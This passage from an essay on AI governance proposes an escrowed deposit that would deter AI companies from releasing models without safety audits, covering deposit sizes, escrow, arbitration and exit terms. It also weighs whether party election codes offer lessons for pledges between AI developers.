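The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an audit takes three weeks and costs $10 million. If the company skips it and releases the model three weeks early, it saves that cost and earns an extra $40 million in profit each week, so it gains $130 million from the breach. To deter the company, the deposit must exceed this gain divided by the probability that someone detects and proves the breach. The last column assumes instead that an early release is worth $1 billion, perhaps because it wins a large contract.

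| Chance of detection and proof | Deposit needed if the gain is $130 million | Deposit needed if the gain is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | $144 million | $1.1 billion |
| **50%** | $260 million | $2 billion |
| **25%** | $520 million | $4 billion |
| **10%** | $1.3 billion | $10 billion |

A missing audit should be easy to detect, but a breach may be harder to prove. Google's argument about its Deep Think release showed how a company can claim that a model is an update and doesn't need a new evaluation. The signatories could therefore assume a 50 per cent chance of proving a breach and each deposit slightly more than $260 million. If the account pays 4 per cent interest and a company could earn 12 per cent by investing the money itself, the deposit costs it about $21 million a year. A company with billions in revenue can afford that, but a start-up may not be able to, so the deposit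 should probably rise and fall with revenue, as the gain from a breach usually does.

A bank could hold the money in escrow, as a neutral party that pays out only under conditions agreed in advance. Before each model release, an accredited auditor would send the bank a dated certificate that the audit was complete. If the company released the model before the certificate arrived, the bank would give the company seven days to object. If the company didn't object, the money would go to a fund for independent safety research. It shouldn't go to the other signatories, because they would then profit from accusing each other.

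If the company objected, three arbitrators would have 30 days to decide whether the release needed an audit and whether one had taken place. The signatories would appoint them for fixed terms before any dispute arose, perhaps choosing a retired judge, an experienced auditor and an AI researcher with no stake in any developer. The task force would be a poor judge, because a company could suspect it of rewarding friends or punishing critics. Daws reports that Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could accredit the auditors, but the companies would control it, so it shouldn't rule on their breaches.

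The signatories would also need to require a year's notice from any company that wants to leave and take back its deposit. Otherwise, a company would withdraw its deposit just before a breach. Lawyers would need to check the whole scheme too, because antitrust rules often limit the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, as King and Lenox observe. A deposit tied to an audit should be easier to defend than one tied to a slower pace of development.

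A deposit that is too small could do harm. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports on ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service. A company that stood to lose $5 million might similarly treat the forfeit as the price of skipping an audit.

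Even a large deposit would ensure only that the audit takes place. The company could still hire a lenient auditor, or read a damning report and release the model anyway. If an executive believed that an early release would win the whole race, and valued that at $500 billion, the deposit would have to exceed $500 billion to deter the release even if detection were certain, which is more than any company could pay.

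### Whether elections are too different to teach anything

A sceptic could accept everything in the first table and still conclude that the comparison is useless. Elections take place under rules that most people understand, the losers usually get to compete again, and a country can recover from a dirty campaign. A race to build powerful AI has never happened before, might have one permanent winner and could do irreversible harm. The evidence on party codes is thin even for parties, so applying it to a very different subject seems reckless.

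The share of party codes that failed, even if someone had counted it, would not be a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI pledge will fail. But the party cases can still show how pledges go wrong, and several of the same failures have already happened in AI. Companies have missed deadlines that nobody enforced, disputed the meaning of their own rules and changed a promise when it became inconvenient. The chemical industry's experience suggests that these problems aren't peculiar to politics.

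The differences between parties and developers can also make a lesson stronger. Ghana's parties campaigned with state vehicles in full view of journalists, under a code they had helped to write, and nobody stopped them. If exposure didn't deter them, it is unlikely to deter a company that can hide a breach and has no voters to face. The same reasoning doesn't work where developers are better placed than parties to keep a pledge. Ghana's party leaders couldn't control armed young men, but that is weak evidence that a chief executive couldn't control a laboratory.

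The objection is strongest on the harm a single failure could do. A pledge with a 95 per cent chance of holding in any one year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years without a breach. Parties can accept that risk because they can reprint posters and fight another election. If one breach by one developer could cause a catastrophe, 60 per cent is far too low, and no party code has ever had to be as reliable as a pledge between developers would need to be.
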